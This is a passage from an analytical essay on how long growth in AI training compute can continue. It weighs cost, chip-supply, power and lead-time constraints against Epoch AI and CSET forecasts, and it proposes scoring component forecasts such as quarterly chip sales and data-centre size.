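| Limit on one run's share of world capacity | Runs stay at 3 months | Runs lengthen 1.4x per year to 8.6 months, then stop | Runs lengthen 1.4x per year without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
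| 10% (about OpenAI's share for all purposes in 2025) | spring 2029 | late 2030 | mid-2032 |
| 40% | spring 2031 | late 2032 | 2036 |
| 100% | mid-2032 | early 2034 | late 2038 |

Lengthening runs from 3 months to 8.6 is a one-off gain of 2.9x, which postpones each date by only a year and a half. Doubling chip speed by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would postpone them by another year. Only a lasting change in one of the growth rates makes much difference. If growth were 4x per year instead of 5x, three-month runs would reach 100% in 2035.

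These dates show when current growth rates become incompatible, but either rate could change before then. The developers' share of the supply may become the tighter constraint. Epoch estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together had 15–20% of operating capacity at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's tripled, they would hold about 80% within five years. For them to keep quadrupling after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch considers that feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth.

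### Forecasts from cost, supply and lead times

Lohn and Musser (2022), at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, asked how long the 3.4-month doubling in training compute that OpenAI reported could last. At Google's cloud prices, training the largest model on that trend would cost more than US GDP by June 2026, or by May 2027 if compute per dollar doubled every two years. From an estimate that about 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year, they also calculated that by December 2025 a single model would need every GPU in every data centre for three years. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, if it had not already.

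They were right that the trend did not last. It implied a model of about 9e25 FLOP by the end of 2021, and no known model reached that size until Grok-3 in February 2025. But Lyzhov had shown the shortfall before they published, so they deserve more credit for explaining the break than for predicting it. Warnings before the break came from Carey's cost calculation in 2018 and from Ben Garfinkel, who according to *On AI and Compute* also thought the pace of progress was unsustainable.

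Lohn and Musser's wider expectations were less accurate. They thought AI research would shift partly away from using ever more compute, and that congestion between processors was arguably the main obstacle to larger models. At the time, Megatron-Turing NLG used 4,480 GPUs. xAI's Colossus later had 200,000 chips, and the compute used in the largest training runs kept growing several-fold per year.

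The predicted end date for OpenAI's trend was robust because the trend grew so much faster than any plausible limit. A tenfold error in the chip supply moved that date by only a year. In the calculation with 5x and 2.5x growth, the same error moves the date by 3.3 years, so a causal forecast for today's slower trend needs much better data.

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examined whether training compute could physically keep growing 4x per year. It estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030.

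| Constraint | Largest possible run (FLOP) | Main premise |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2e28 to 2e30 | US data-centre capacity grows 10–30% per year, and developers train across several sites |
| Chips | 1e29 to 5e30 | Production of AI chips grows 30–100% per year |
| Data | 6e28 to 2e32 | Images, audio and video supplement text |
| Latency (the minimum time to pass data through a model) | 3e30 to 1e32 | Developers can process more data at once as models grow |

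Epoch concluded that a training run of 2e29 FLOP, roughly on the 4x trend, would likely be feasible by 2030. It left open whether anyone would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars required, so the forecast will not have failed if companies choose not to fund such a run.

Most of the inputs that can be checked are on schedule or ahead of it. If chip production grows 30–100% a year and chips get 44% faster each year, new capacity should grow between 1.9x and 2.9x per year, and the measured 2.5x is inside that range. Epoch expected AI data centres in the US to have about 30 GW of power by 2030. It later estimated that running every AI chip sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would already take about 30 GW. The first figure covers only the US and the second covers the whole world, but Epoch's assumption about power now looks cautious. Epoch also expected single campuses of 1 to 5 GW by 2030,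 and in November 2026 the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle had about 1,037 MW of power for computing equipment alone.

The compute used in known training runs, including GPT-6 Astra, has not grown as fast as these inputs. Unless a developer has done a larger run in secret, developers' decisions about how to use their chips have limited the largest run more than any of the four constraints has.

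Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth would slow because larger projects take longer to build. A company can rent a small cluster immediately and buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year. A new data centre takes one to two years to build, and a cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. Epoch estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. Investors would also want to see returns from one step before paying for a much larger one. OpenAI's compute was worth more than $15 billion and growing 2.2x per year, so on trend OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Adjusting for lead times, Epoch moved that date to around 2035.

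That date depends heavily on how the delays add up. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is 1.8 orders of magnitude, so a single delay of one year per tenfold increase would move the date only to 2032 or 2033. Epoch gets 2035 because it assumes the delays accumulate.

So far, OpenAI has not slowed down. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The building times were reasonable, since Epoch now finds that a gigawatt-scale site takes about 2.1 years. But Epoch had earlier cited late 2029 or 2030 as the due date for Meta's Hyperion site, and its current data shows 3.7 million H100-equivalents there by January 2028. Companies seem willing to start building the next site before they know how much the last one earned.

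The forecast is still open because it concerned a company's total compute, and Epoch allowed that training runs might keep growing 5x per year for another one to two years by taking a larger share of that total. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts a later slowdown, with training compute growing three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Stagnant budgets would slow growth by about that much, because growth would then come mainly from cheaper computation. Epoch measures the growth in computation per dollar at 1.49x per year, which is a quarter as fast as 5x on a logarithmic scale.

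### Do causes justify a longer extrapolation?

People who favour causal models argue that forecasters can't tell that a trend will end if they fit it without its causes. The run-length example supports this argument, and so does OpenAI's 2018 trend, where a simple cost calculation gave a reason to expect an end that could not be predicted from the data points.

Their opponents reply that trends often continue after people have argued that they must stop. Better engineering overcame the obstacle that Lohn and Musser identified, traffic between processors, and OpenAI kept growing after Epoch described delays that should have slowed it. People notice obstacles more easily than they foresee solutions, so causal forecasts tend to be too pessimistic. Knowing a cause may also add little accuracy. In the studies of other technologies, forecasts that used actual production figures were barely more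 accurate than those that assumed a constant yearly rate.

Causal models also have more parts that can be wrong. Epoch's combined trend for the three factors has an 80% interval of 3.6x to 4.9x per year, wider than the 3.7x to 4.6x from fitting training compute directly. Each part usually needs its own extrapolation, which can also fail. The computing power of newly sold chips grew about 6x per year in 2023 and has grown 2.5x since, so a supply forecast from the 2023 rate would have failed within a year or two.

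The factors can also compensate for one another. A forecaster who holds chip growth constant when run length reaches its limit will predict a slowdown that developers might avoid by buying more chips. Causal models can also miss changes in strategy. A forecaster looking only for shortages of chips or power would not have predicted that GPT-5 would use less training compute than GPT-4.5.

The causes of compute growth can be used to show that a growth rate can't last beyond a certain date, especially when compute is growing much faster than the inputs it depends on. They are much less useful for predicting the path before that date. Epoch's 2024 report shows that 4x growth to 2030 is probably possible, which removes one reason for doubting the trend but doesn't make the trend likely. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that exponential growth will continue across all the key trends. It lists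 investor sentiment, regulation, supply bottlenecks and automated research as the most credible reasons for a deviation, and most of these are hard to predict from chip or power data. Knowing the causes therefore justifies a longer extrapolation only if the forecaster can also defend a forecast of each cause over the same period.

### Testing the parts separately

A causal model's main advantage for validation is that forecasters can test its parts sooner than its overall prediction. The known record for training compute can stand for more than a year, but chip makers report sales every quarter, and satellite images and building permits show data centres long before anyone trains a model there.

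Some component forecasts can already be scored. Epoch AI's site data listed Colossus 2 at 1.1 million H100-equivalents for July 2026, and by November Epoch estimated 1.5 million. Others will be ready to score within about a year.

| Component | Forecast | When to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5 times the level of a year earlier | Each quarter |
| Length of the largest runs | About 8.6 months | Mid-2027, if developers disclose it |
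| OpenAI's data-centre power | "Low double-digit" GW, up from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 (OpenAI's internal forecast) | End of 2027 |
| Largest single site | 6 million H100-equivalents if the record keeps doubling every seven months, 3.7 million on current plans | January 2028 |

The last row shows that growth in the largest site will fall below its recent trend unless a company announces a larger site or expands an existing one. This would not necessarily slow compute growth in the largest runs, because developers could train across several sites.

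Quarterly results need careful interpretation because chip sales vary with product generations. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the Google-designed chips Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. That pace would mean 16-fold growth in a year, so forecasters should not extrapolate from it. Epoch AI also sees signs that total sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but these are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation. A test of sales growth should therefore cover at least one full product cycle.

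Even success on every row of the table would not validate a forecast of the largest training run, because the share of a developer's chips used for that run would remain uncertain. If that share halves while chip supply doubles, the run will not grow, even if the supply forecast was exactly right. Good component data can still narrow the possibilities. If chip supply falls far short of its forecast, 5x growth becomes implausible years before the share in the table reaches its limit, even if developers do not disclose their training compute.
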